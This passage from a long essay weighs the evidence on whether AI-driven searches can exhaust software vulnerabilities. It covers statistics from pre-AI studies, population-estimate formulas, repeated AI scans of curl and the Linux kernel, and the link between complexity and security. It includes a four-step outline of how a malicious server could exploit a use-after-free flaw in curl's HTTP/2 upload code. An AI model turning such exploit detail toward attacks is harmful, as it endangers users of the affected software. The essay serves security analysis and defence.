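The *K*/*t* law cannot hold forever. A finite program has a bug that is hardest to find, and once a search gets past it, no bugs are left. Brady and colleagues expect the law to hold only while the number of tests is far below the number of different inputs the program can process. Code that takes just two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so random testing of a large program never comes near that limit.

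Fuzzing with random inputs would almost never have triggered the SACK flaw in OpenBSD, but someone reading the code only had to notice a missing check. A model that reasons about code can therefore make some of the hardest bugs easy to find without running more tests. This is the best reason to think that AI can find all the vulnerabilities in a program, which fuzzing could not do.

But which bugs are hard to find depends on who is searching. Brady and colleagues observed that a testing team soon reaches diminishing returns, and that someone else who takes over the program often finds important bugs quickly. The first team had exhausted only the bugs that its own tests could reach. Something similar may have happened when OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber searched Firefox after several other models.

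### What happened to real programs before AI

If vulnerabilities run out, people should find fewer of them over time in a version of a program that no longer changes. Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* looked for this decline in a US government database of vulnerabilities. Rescorla took the programs with the most entries, worked out when each flaw first appeared in a release, and discarded unusable records, which left 1,391 vulnerabilities.

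Rescorla first followed four systems from their release: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically significant decline in the rate of discovery. Rescorla then grouped the flaws by the year they appeared, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clear decline only for 1999. Pooling all the data gave a downward curve, but this was partly a bias, because the records covered only a few years and recent programs could not yet have old flaws. Even with that bias, the fastest depletion Rescorla could get was a half-life of about two and a half years, and the data were also consistent with no depletion at all. Restricting the analysis to serious flaws made the decline slightly slower.

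The database often listed only the recent versions that a flaw affected, which made flaws look younger than they were. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter avoided this by searching OpenBSD's source history by hand to find when each vulnerability entered the code. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first, so if its flaws were not running out, those in other systems probably weren't either.

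The study covered 140 vulnerabilities over seven and a half years, from version 2.3 in May 1998 to November 2005. Of these, 87 were already in version 2.3. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. The expected number of reports per day fell from 0.051 to 0.024. It still took at least 2.6 years to find half of the older flaws.

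Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only one fitted acceptably. With that model, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in version 2.3, leaving about 40. This estimate should be treated with caution because the model's reporting rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/*t*, much like the *K*/*t* law, so the predicted total of flaws found never levels off. The observed decline in reports is better evidence than the estimate of how many flaws remained.

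Later changes introduced the other 53 vulnerabilities, so developers were adding vulnerabilities while other people were removing them. Niels Provos added the SACK flaw six months after the study's starting version, and the study didn't count it because nobody knew about it. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones.

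None of these studies could measure how hard people were looking, so their counts are open to the same doubt as Firefox's release totals. Reports might hold steady even as vulnerabilities ran out, if more people were searching each year. After Heartbleed drew attention to OpenSSL, people found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities in it by the end of 2016, according to *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020). Its earlier record had looked better largely because few people were searching.

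Flaw lifetimes are less sensitive than flaw counts to how hard people search. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) wrote a program that estimates from a project's history when a flaw entered the code, and checked it on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin was already known. They applied it to 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects. The average lifetime was about four years, ranging across projects from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL.

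The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential curve, which means that people found about the same fraction of the remaining flaws each year. Anderson's bugs, which are all equally hard to find, would produce the same curve. With a four-year average, about 8% of flaws last more than ten years and under 1% last more than twenty. But the data include only flaws that people eventually found. The AI searches of 2026 found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old, which suggests that flaws that are harder to find were underrepresented in the earlier data.

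Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that the average age of the flaws developers fixed was rising over time. If searches had been clearing out the old flaws, most discoveries should eventually have come from recent code, and the average age should have fallen. However, code in general was also getting older. In some projects, vulnerable code was increasingly younger than the rest, which the researchers consider a possible sign of maturity. Fuzzing did not significantly change how long memory-related flaws survived. This evidence suggests that the older tools were not using up the supply of flaws quickly, whatever its size.

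### Estimating what is left from two searches

Biologists cannot count every frog in a pond, so they estimate the total from the ones they catch. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) proposed estimating the number of vulnerabilities in a program the same way. In one method, a team searches twice for the same length of time and removes whatever it finds. If the second search finds far fewer vulnerabilities than the first, they are running out.

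Suppose that each hunt catches the same fraction *p* of the frogs present. The first hunt catches *n*₁ = *pN*. The second catches the same fraction of what remains, which is *n*₂ = *p*(*N* − *n*₁) = *n*₁(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives 1 − *n*₂/*n*₁, and so

*N* = *n*₁² / (*n*₁ − *n*₂).

In Geer's example, the first catch is 78 frogs and the second is 57. The estimated population is 78² / (78 − 57), or about 290 frogs, of which about 155 are still in the pond.

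For software, a hunt is a search of the code, and removal is a repair. The estimate is reliable only if both searches use the same effort and skill, no new flaws appear between them, and all flaws are equally easy to find. The catches must also be large, because the estimate depends on the difference between them. With catches of 78 and 57, chance could easily move that difference by 12 in either direction, which would put the estimated total between about 190 and 650.

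The estimate is further off when some flaws are harder to find than others. If a program has 100 easy flaws, each with a 50% chance of being found in a search, and 1,000 hard ones with a 1% chance, the first search finds about 60 flaws and the second finds about 35 more. The formula then gives an estimate of 60² / (60 − 35) = 144 flaws, when the program started with 1,100. Discoveries fall steeply because the easy flaws are running out, and the formula leaves out most of the hard ones. A falling number of discoveries is therefore weak evidence that a program has few flaws left.

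A better searcher causes the opposite problem. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox and Mythos Preview then found 271, so the formula would give a negative number of flaws. The increase reflects a stronger second search and can't be used to estimate how many flaws are left.

Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, use the formula to argue that vulnerabilities were dense all along. They work for HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws. They compare two human teams that find 80 and 60 flaws, implying a total of 320, with an AI system that finds 800 and then 720, implying 8,000. They invented both pairs of numbers, so the larger total follows from their choice of example. Their broader point, that weak searches made programs seem to have fewer flaws than they did, fits what happened to Firefox. But a program can have many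 flaws and still run out of them if each search finds a large enough share.

### How often two people find the same flaw

In Geer's other method, the biologist marks 41 frogs, releases them, and later catches 62, six of which have marks. Since about a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch is estimated to be about a tenth of the frogs in the pond, which gives a total of 41 × 62 / 6, or about 424. The flaws that two independent searchers both find correspond to the marked frogs in the second catch. The rate of rediscovery therefore indicates roughly what share of the flaws a searcher has found, again provided that all flaws are equally easy to find.

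In 2017, RAND estimated that outsiders independently discover about 5.7% of zero-days within a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Zero Day Dilemma*. At that rate, an attacker could keep half of a stockpile secret for almost 12 years. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris published a higher estimate the same year, of 15% to 20% within a year, which would cut that time to 3–4.5 years. Both estimates could be right, because the rate of rediscovery should vary with the software studied and the difficulty of the flaws.

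Rescorla had used the chance of rediscovery to question whether publishing flaws does any good. When a researcher publishes a flaw along with its repair, attackers can use it during the patch gap. If the researcher keeps quiet, nobody comes to harm unless an attacker also finds it. Publishing therefore reduces the expected harm only if

*p* × (*C*_private + *C*_public) > *C*_public.

Here *p* is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently, *C*_private is the damage attackers do while only they know of it, and *C*_public is the damage they do after it becomes public. Publishing is justified only if the private damage is more than 16 times the public damage when *p* is 5.7%, or more than four times when *p* is 20%. Both values of *p* are one-year rates, so they are too low for a flaw that could stay in use for a decade, and Rescorla's conclusion depends heavily on *p* being small.

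That was controversial even then. In a 2004 mailing-list discussion, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that experience showed other people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla replied that the question had not received enough study. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) reported a falling rate of vulnerability reports in OpenBSD's older code, but the larger study with Schechter showed that the decline began later and was slower than this analysis had predicted.

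Widely available AI models probably raise *p*. Two people who run the same model on the same public code are likely to find many of the same flaws, so a defender's silence does little to stop an attacker who can easily repeat the search. As *p* approaches one, Rescorla's inequality favours publishing whenever attackers would do any damage by exploiting flaws in secret. The overlap also makes each repair more likely to remove a flaw that an attacker already knows about. An attacker with a model that nobody else has, or a different way of searching, could still know of flaws that the defender's model misses every time.

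## What repeated AI searches of curl and the Linux kernel found

A single search cannot show how many flaws it missed. In 2026, however, several companies searched the same small program, curl, one after another, and its maintainers judged the reports and published the results. Curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, and it runs in phones, cars, games consoles and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations.

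Curl has about 176,000 lines of C code, and its developers have written each line about four times on average. Before the AI searches of 2026, fuzzers had tested it for years and outside firms had audited it four times. If cheap searches can find all the vulnerabilities in a widely used program, curl should be one of the first programs where they do.

### One flaw in May, eighteen in June

By spring 2026, AI tools from OpenAI and the security firms AISLE and ZeroPath had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl in less than a year. About a dozen of the fixes were for vulnerabilities. Someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview ran a first scan with it for the project, and Stenberg received the results on 6 May. He described them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026).

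The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team decided that three were documented behaviour, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The scan also found about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg called the hype around the model "primarily marketing". He added that earlier AI tools had found the easy bugs and that new ones were slowly becoming harder to find, as would be expected if the supply were shrinking. But more reports arrived while he was drafting the post, and he expected others to follow.

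On 24 June curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities in one release. The previous record was eleven, set in 2016 after an audit by Cure53, according to Security.NL's *Curl patcht recordaantal kwetsbaarheden, waaronder 25 jaar oud lek*. Curl rated four of the 18 medium and fourteen low, on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. AISLE (2026) credits Stenberg's post about Mythos with prompting the rush of searches that led to the record. AISLE found six of the 18, and the next most successful AI security firm found three.

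One of the six flaws AISLE found had been in curl since March 2001, making it the oldest yet reported there. If an application changed the certificate it used to identify itself, curl might still send the next request over a connection opened with the old certificate.

The Mythos scan in May reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities in curl, but the June release fixed at least two that were already in the code at the time of the scan. Both were use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after giving it up. According to curl's public vulnerability list, *CVEs*, one dated from version 7.88.0 (2023) and the other from version 8.13.0 (2025).

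The maintainers then accepted no vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August, a break Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). He later called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while.

### Empty lists in August

On 24 August Stenberg wrote that only three vulnerabilities were waiting for the next release. Mythos could find no more, and OpenAI's Codex Security showed "an empty list". AISLE then ran its own system on curl, and a day later Stenberg posted the score as Mythos 0, AISLE 29. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) states that six of AISLE's reports received CVE numbers within days, all of low severity. The 2 September release fixed nine vulnerabilities in curl and its library, including those six.

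On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic reported something worse. Anthropic had built a service called OSS Scanner, which searches important open-source projects for flaws, and it had turned up a way for a malicious server to run its own code on a machine that uploads a file to it. Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, explains the attack roughly as follows:

1. An application uploads a file over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers on one connection. Curl keeps a record of each transfer in memory.
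2. The server halts the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but leaves the connection open. Curl ends the transfer and forgets to erase one pointer to its record.
3. The application releases the record. While curl is shutting down, it takes new memory for incoming data, which can land exactly where the record used to be. Curl also sends the server a request that gives away memory addresses the attacker needs.
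4. Curl follows the leftover pointer to what it believes is one of its own functions. The server has by now overwritten that address, so curl runs whatever the server chose.

The attack works only if the upload is about 135 kilobytes, the server has a valid certificate and curl's memory has the right layout, which differs between systems. The most likely result is a crash. Curl's maintainers therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical, but it was only the third flaw rated high since 2021, and they brought the next release forward by two weeks. The flaw affects versions 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, according to Root.cz's *Curl má chybu v nahrávání dat přes HTTP/2*, so it dates from February 2025. The May scan with Mythos covered curl's HTTP/2 code but missed the flaw.

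The 14 October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, another record, and AISLE (2026) had found 18 of them. By 16 October the maintainers had confirmed five more.

AISLE has a commercial interest in these results because it sells code audits, and Fort's account ends with an invitation to buy one. The AI company Cohere bought AISLE in November. AISLE's counts are still trustworthy because curl's maintainers decided which reports deserved a CVE. Stenberg credits AISLE with 35 CVEs in total, more than any other group or person has found in curl.

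The comparison with the AI laboratories is less convincing. AISLE had been working on curl since 2025 and had skilled staff to check its findings, while nobody has published how much effort went into the scans that found nothing. Anthropic also reported the year's most serious curl flaw three weeks after AISLE began its August search.

### Forty-five claims in November

Because Anthropic had found that flaw, curl signed up for regular scans by OSS Scanner. The first results arrived on 5 November and listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity. According to Stenberg (2026), *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were real mistakes but "just bugs", and three were not bugs at all. For the last, the proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it was meant to remove.

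The tool correctly identified a mistake in 41 of 45 cases, and a vulnerability in five. Stenberg thinks AI models are still poor at telling vulnerabilities from other mistakes, though he says the same of human reporters. Many of the findings were also theoretical, meaning no user had ever run into the problem.

The reports then slowed for a while. In the week to 21 November, curl received eight and confirmed none, according to the newsletter *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). Two weeks later Anthropic sent another 25 findings, all of which it rated low severity. The maintainers put off judging them until after the release planned for 9 December, for which 19 vulnerabilities were already waiting, according to the newsletter of 5 December. In April Stenberg had guessed that curl might publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but the maintainers had confirmed 81 by mid-November.

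### The age of newly found flaws

In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Stenberg proposed a way to tell whether such a search is nearing its end. Once tools can find nearly every flaw, the age of newly reported flaws should drop towards zero, and developers should have fewer bugs to fix.

Curl records the age of its vulnerabilities, but not of its ordinary bugs. In April 2026 Stenberg plotted the average and median age of vulnerabilities at the time they were reported, along with the rate of bug fixes. Neither the ages nor the rate had begun to fall, and he concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs. He also warned that one project is weak evidence.

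The public list of vulnerabilities gives the first version that each flaw affected, so it can be used to work out the ages of more recently fixed flaws. The nine that curl fixed in September had entered the code between August 2015 and May 2025. Their median age was a little over six years, and three were more than ten years old. They were no younger than the four-year average that Alexopoulos and colleagues found in other projects before AI. The June batch was more mixed, with at least four flaws under a year old and at least two over twenty. These batches are too small to establish a trend, but the ages had not dropped to zero.

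The figures Stenberg publishes with every release, most recently in *curl 8.23.0* (2026), can also be used to update the rate of bug fixes.

| Release date in 2026 | Days since previous release | Bug fixes | Bug fixes per day | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | 49 | 282 | 5.8 | 8 |
| 24 June | 56 | 276 | 4.9 | 18 |
| 2 September | 70 | 302 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 14 October | 42 | 281 | 6.7 | 24 |

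The rate seemed to be falling until September, then rose above its April level. The September figures cover the month when curl took no vulnerability reports, so the dip may have little to do with how many bugs were left.

Stenberg's measure is better at showing that a search is unfinished than at showing that it is complete. An old flaw in a new report proves that earlier searches missed something, but if a tool reports only young flaws, it may just have found everything it can recognise. Suppose that developers add ten flaws a year for 25 years, and that a tool can recognise nine in ten. Its first thorough search removes 225 of the 250. A year later it can find only nine more, all less than a year old, so the measure suggests that the search is over even though 25 old flaws remain. The average age of the flaws found will rise again once a tool can recognise those.

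### Better workflows and more flaws in Linux

A team at Arizona State University searched the Linux kernel, which is many times larger than curl, several times, improving its methods as it went. Yan Shoshitaishvili, who led the work with undergraduate students, presented it at the 2026 Black Hat security conference (summarised in WeLiveSecurity, 2026). The team's benchmark was the 479 kernel vulnerabilities that Mythos had found, according to the Washington Post.

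With earlier GPT models the team found about 300 flaws. It attributed the difference to the workflow around Mythos, the steps through which the surrounding software leads the model. It built similar workflows around three GPT models and found about 600. Then it trained the models on the properties of past vulnerabilities and found about 1,000. By then the team was finding flaws faster than it could write them up for the maintainers with proposed fixes, so these are largely the team's own counts, not the number the maintainers had accepted.

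If the team had stopped at 300, its results would not have shown that better use of the same family of models could find more than three times as many.

In a ten-day search in October that cost about $1.2 million, OpenAI found 2,300 candidate flaws, reproduced 1,700 of them and turned 948 into the working exploits already mentioned, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). During the search, other contributors fixed more than 100 additional flaws that could give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

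The counts of 300, 600, 1,000 and 1,700 measure how many flaws the tools could find in the kernel, not growth in the number of flaws it contained. Many of the flaws found in the summer were probably still unfixed in October, so the lists may overlap heavily. Curl is a better test of whether repeated searches run out of flaws to find, because its maintainers fixed most of each batch before the next search.

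The kernel work leads WeLiveSecurity to hope that AI might finish searching all old software, after which only better models would bring new discoveries. But models have kept improving, and nobody using a particular method could tell when it had reached its limit.

### What it means when a tool finds nothing

Saxe recalls that the security researcher Halvar Flake likened finding bugs to fishing in a murky lake, where nobody can see how many fish there are. If you fish for a long time and stop catching anything, the lake may be empty, but you may also have the wrong pole, or need a net or an underwater drone that hunts fish.

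That is close to what happened to curl in August. All six flaws that AISLE reported that week were already in the code when the other tools returned empty lists. If a tool had a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would miss all six in only one scan out of 64. The tools that found nothing must therefore have had a much smaller chance of finding each flaw, or some common cause made them miss all six.

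One possible cause is how sure a model must be before it reports anything. In May, Stenberg guessed from the lack of false alarms that the Mythos scan had a high threshold for certainty. A tool with a high threshold stops reporting early because it leaves out doubtful findings. Anthropic's November scan was far readier to call a bug a vulnerability, and maintainers agreed with only one such claim in nine. A project that wants to know whether anything is left to find would learn more from a scan like November's, but would have to do much more checking.

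Estimates that rely on a search finding nothing fail in the same way. Mythos found one vulnerability in curl in May and none in August. From those results, the formula for estimating a frog population from two hunts would put the total number of vulnerabilities at one.

A search that finds nothing still has some value. Anyone who ran Mythos on curl in the same way that week, including an attacker, would probably have found nothing either. Stenberg has noticed that different people now send in detailed duplicates of each other's reports, which suggests that they are searching in similar ways. But attackers can change their methods, and published fixes help them do it. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how researchers feed each newly announced batch of curl fixes to their models to look for similar mistakes nearby.

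### Why low severity is encouraging, and how far

Curl still has vulnerabilities, but most of those that remain seem to be minor. The June and September releases fixed 27 vulnerabilities, five of medium severity and none of high severity. "New findings tend to be less serious", Stenberg told network engineers in October in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). He describes many of them as "crazy combos", sequences of options and function calls that a model has put together and no real application is likely to use. Fort agrees that the remaining vulnerabilities tend to be in narrow configurations.

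The optimists can take this as partial support. If an attacker who searches curl mostly finds flaws that are not worth using, curl is becoming secure in the sense that matters to working engineers, which is that a usable flaw takes more effort to find than it is worth. Its many trivial flaws would then be a nuisance to the maintainers but of little use to attackers.

The low severity of the curl flaws found in 2026 may owe more to thirty years of careful engineering than to the serious flaws running out, because curl's flaws were mostly minor before the AI searches too. Curl had published only two high-severity flaws between 2021 and the summer of 2026, and more than nine in ten of the reports it received over the last few years were below high severity. Another reason for caution is that the one high-severity flaw went undetected through 19 months of fuzzing, review and AI scanning.

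The other reason is that in the autumn the maintainers began to raise the bar for a low-severity vulnerability, so that more of the unlikely cases became "just bugs". The policy is reasonable, since a flaw that no application can trigger hardly lets anyone do what an owner forbids. But some of the 36 "just bugs" from November might have been given a CVE in June. The maintainers confirmed about 15% or 16% of reports as vulnerabilities in spring, against 11% of the November batch. Nobody can say how much of that drop comes from the new standard and how much from the scanner's tendency to over-report, so it is poor evidence that curl is running out of flaws.

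Curl's record also does not carry over to larger programs. In mid-October the Linux kernel's maintainers fixed, with a four-line change, a use-after-free flaw in the code that accepts new TCP connections. The flaw had been in the kernel since version 4.4, released in January 2016, and an attacker could trigger it over the network without logging in. It scored 9.8 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported it, and the company's Claude model wrote an exploit that takes full control of servers that have a certain networking feature turned on. Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by early November, but the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had counted about 2.1 million servers that accept such connections and had already noticed strangers scanning for them.

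## Whether complexity makes systems less secure

The Linux kernel has many times more code than curl. AI has found flaws in the kernel that let an attacker take over a server, while most of the flaws it finds in curl are minor. Many security engineers would expect this, because they regard complexity as the worst threat to security. If they are right, systems could become less secure even if AI finds flaws faster than ever, because AI also helps people build larger systems.

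### Where the claim comes from

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how to design the parts of a system that control access to information. One of its principles, economy of mechanism, is to keep the design as simple and small as possible, because ordinary use does not reveal security mistakes. Users notice when a program prints the wrong total, but they don't notice a hidden way past its password check, because honest users never try it. Someone therefore has to read the software line by line, which works only when the software is small. Levchenko (2017) was still teaching the principle from the original paper in *CSE 127*.

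This argument depends on how much code a reader can read, so AI weakens it. Anthropic's model went through nearly 6,000 of Firefox's C++ files in two weeks.

Schneier (1999), in *A Plea for Simplicity*, called complexity the worst enemy of security and predicted that security would get worse as systems became more complex. In a newsletter the next year, Schneier (2000) gave five reasons. Complex systems have more bugs, their modules often fail where they meet, and they are harder to test, understand and analyse. Schneier and Vance (2025), in *Complexity Is the Worst Enemy of Security*, restated the principle and discussed two new studies that apply it to organisations.

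One premise of Schneier's 1999 essay has aged badly. He wrote that "no amount of beta testing can uncover a security flaw", because tests show whether a product does its job and not what else it allows. In Mozilla's search, the model tests what else a product allows by writing an attack and running it. Schneier's economic premise, that companies have little reason to keep products simple because customers pay for features and speed, has held up better.

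### Size, interactions and understanding

"Complexity" can mean that a system is large, that its parts affect one another in many ways, or that people find it hard to understand. AI affects each of these differently.

The simplest way complexity can make a system less secure is through size. If programmers make mistakes at a steady rate, twice as much code has twice as many mistakes. Schneier predicted in 2000 that Windows 2000 would have more security bugs than Windows NT 4.0 and Windows 98 combined. Those two had 16.5 million and 18 million lines of code, and estimates for Windows 2000 ran from 35 million to 60 million, so a constant rate of mistakes is enough to produce his prediction.

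The number of possible interactions in a system can grow much faster than its size. A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of components, which is 45 pairs for 10 components and 4,950 for 100. Any pair could interact in a way that nobody planned. Schneier's example was Microsoft Word, which became a security problem once documents could carry small programs and spread viruses. The Spectre flaw of 2018 was subtler because, as Aitel and Geer (2025) point out in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, no single line of code was faulty. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next, and attackers could use this guessing to make correct software leak secrets.

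The number of combinations of more than two parts grows faster still. Schneier considered a system with on-off settings. Ten settings allow 1,024 configurations, thirty allow about a billion, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. A computer checking a billion per second would need some 40 trillion years to check all 10³⁰. A machine can easily check the 4,950 pairs among a hundred settings, but no speed-up will let it try every configuration. A tool therefore has to work out from the code which settings can affect each other.

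In most systems, few pairs of components can interact. If each of 100 components exchanges data with only six others, the system has 300 connections to check instead of 4,950, and the number of connections grows in proportion to the number of components. Mozilla relies on this when it calls Firefox complex but not arbitrarily so. Mozilla's view is compatible with Schneier's view that modules are a source of flaws, because dividing a program into modules reduces the number of connections, and the flaws that come from interactions then collect at the connections that remain.

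How hard a system is to understand depends on who is reading it. In a June 2025 article, Aitel and Geer thought that AI models could not yet match an average person at finding bugs by reading code, partly because a model could process only about a few long novels' worth of text at once. Within a year, models were finding flaws that experts had missed for decades. The article also warned that people might lose track of why AI-written code exists, and Mozilla expresses the same worry in its footnote about keeping software understandable.

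### Whether complicated files have more flaws

If complexity causes vulnerabilities, the more complex parts of a program should contain more of them. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 34 releases of Firefox and on the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. The study used 28 measurements of each file, which covered its complexity (such as its length and its links to other files), how often and how heavily developers had changed it, and how many people had worked on it. A file counted as vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release.

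For 24 of the 28 measurements, vulnerable files differed from the rest in both programs, mostly in the expected direction. A statistical model that used all three kinds of measurement picked out more than 80% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25% of the others. But because fewer than 1.4% of files were vulnerable, fewer than one in twenty of the flagged files had a known vulnerability. In one Firefox release the model flagged 2,640 files, which would take one engineer over seven years to inspect at a file a day.

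Complexity was the weakest predictor of vulnerable files. On the Linux kernel, models that used only complexity never met the study's target of finding 70% of the vulnerable files with at most 25% false alarms. On Firefox, they found most of the vulnerable files, but the files they flagged contained 74% to 85% of all the code. Inspecting those files meant reading at most 7% less code than finding the same number of vulnerabilities by inspecting files at random. The complicated files therefore had hardly more known vulnerabilities per line than the rest of the browser.

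A file's history predicted vulnerabilities better than its complexity did. In Firefox, models based on past changes and on who had made them flagged files with 1.2 to 1.7 times the average number of known vulnerabilities per line, which reduced the code reviewers would have to read to find those vulnerabilities by 16% to 42%. This matters for AI because coding tools let developers change code much more often.

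Other studies disagree about whether complexity itself is linked to vulnerabilities. *On the Relationship between Software Complexity and Security* (2020) reviews one that found a positive correlation across 52 Firefox releases, and another that compared code before and after 2,875 security patches and found that vulnerable code was usually more complex. But *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components*, by Neuhaus, Zimmermann and Zeller, found no such correlation in Mozilla's code. Vulnerable components were instead alike in the other code they used. Of 14 components that imported one file, 13 had needed security repairs.

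Size may explain much of the disagreement, because long files tend to score high on most measures of complexity. CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, describes an analysis of 55 million lines of code from 250 open-source projects in which the number of faults rose in a straight line with the amount of code. A constant rate of mistakes per line would produce this pattern. If interactions between parts of the code caused most faults, the number of faults should have risen faster than the amount of code.

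These studies count only flaws that people have found, so files may look safe because nobody searched them. Measurements of single files also provide little information about interactions between separate programs, such as an email client and a word processor. The evidence supports the claim that larger programs have more vulnerabilities, but only weakly supports the claim that complexity adds much beyond size.

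### What the yearly CVE totals measure

People who think security is getting worse often point to the growing number of published vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's public catalogue began in 1999 with 321 entries (CVE Program, 2020). In 2000 it grew by about three entries a day (The Daily Swig, *Automation and federalized structure are strategic priorities for MITRE Corporation*). In 2014 the program warned that it might soon need more than the 9,999 numbers a year that its old format allowed. In this table, the totals for 2016 and 2017 come from SecAlerts' *The CVE Turns 21*, and the later figures are sums of the monthly counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

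| Year | New CVE entries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 321 (the first list) | CVE Program |
| 2000 | about 1,100 | The Daily Swig |
| 2016 | 6,447 | SecAlerts |
| 2017 | 14,714 | SecAlerts |
| 2020 | 14,287 | Epoch AI |
| 2021 | 19,862 | Epoch AI |
| 2022 | 24,647 | Epoch AI |
| 2023 | 28,312 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 39,718 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 47,801 | Epoch AI |
| 2026, to 5 December | 109,348 | Epoch AI |

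Even basic counts of vulnerabilities are uncertain. The CVE Program (2021) reported 18,395 entries for 2020, about 4,000 more than Epoch AI did. Some entries are not vulnerabilities, and in 2025 the database VulnDB marked 311 disclosures that way, according to jericho.blog's *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean* (2026).

The larger problem is that a CVE entry records when someone published a flaw, not when a programmer made the mistake. Poleg (2026), in *Software vulnerabilities published per month*, explains that the total depends on how many people are looking for flaws, how many organisations may assign CVE numbers and how readily they do so. The total more than doubled between 2016 and 2017, too fast for changes in the software to explain. In February 2024 the Linux project gained the right to assign its own CVE numbers and began giving them to thousands of bug fixes. Dips can be just as misleading,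 and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that they often mean people are on holiday.

In 2026, growth in CVE entries came first from new cataloguing and later from AI. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, traced most of the early growth to two organisations. GitHub published 4,313 entries from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, largely by assigning CVE numbers to flaws it had already listed elsewhere. The security company VulnCheck published 837, up from 26. Flaws found by AI still made up under 1% of the total. Gamblin forecast 65,632 entries for the year.

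The actual total passed that in September. Monthly entries tripled between April and November, from 5,649 to 17,223, as companies ran AI searches on more software. *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* (Poleg, 2026) reports that serious flaws from twenty large vendors also climbed steeply, so cataloguing cannot explain all of the increase. In Epoch AI's data, half of the 2026 entries are scored high or critical severity, up from 41% in 2025.

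So the 2026 total mostly reflects a surge in searching, much of it through old code. Growing complexity may partly explain the slower rise before 2026, but testing that would require counting flaws per line of code and per hour of searching, and nobody has either figure for the world's software. Many of the flaws are also too simple to blame on complexity. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* counted 48,196 entries for 2025, and roughly 10,000 of them came from three long-familiar kinds of mistake, including SQL injection, in which a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command without checking it.

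### Density times volume

The complexity argument does not need AI to write worse code than people do. The number of flaws in a body of software is

flaws = density × lines of code,

where density is the average number of flaws per line. AI can lower the density and still leave more flaws, if it increases the amount of code by more.

*A Bayesian Network Approach to Assess and Predict Software Quality* (2016) reports that Tomcat, a widely used web server, had 0.07 known vulnerabilities of at least moderate importance per thousand lines of code. At that rate, 10 million lines contain 700 vulnerabilities. If AI cuts the rate fivefold, to 0.014, while the code grows tenfold, to 100 million lines, the total doubles to 1,400. If AI improves only the new code, the old code keeps its 700 vulnerabilities and the new code adds 1,260, for a total of 1,960.

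Nobody has measured either factor for software as a whole. Aitel and Geer report that AI wrote 25% of new code at Google at the end of 2024, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) puts the share at about 50% by early 2026. The latest figure is 75%. If Google's engineers still wrote as much by hand as before, a 75% share would mean four times as much new code. But AI probably replaces some of what they would have written, so the growth may be much smaller.

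Vulnerability density also varies from program to program. The Tomcat study had predicted 0.006 vulnerabilities per thousand lines from a statistical model, less than a tenth of the observed figure. It attributed the gap to smaller systems, which seem to have a higher density than very large ones such as Windows. If so, a program that grew tenfold would have fewer than ten times as many flaws.

Where the new code goes also matters. If the 100 million lines are ten separate programs of 10 million lines each, each program has 140 vulnerabilities instead of 700, so someone who uses only one of them is better off even though the total has doubled. A company that runs all ten has twice as many vulnerabilities as before, as does anyone whose single program has grown tenfold. The equation supports the pessimists only if people and companies run more code, which they have done for decades.

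### How secure AI-written code is

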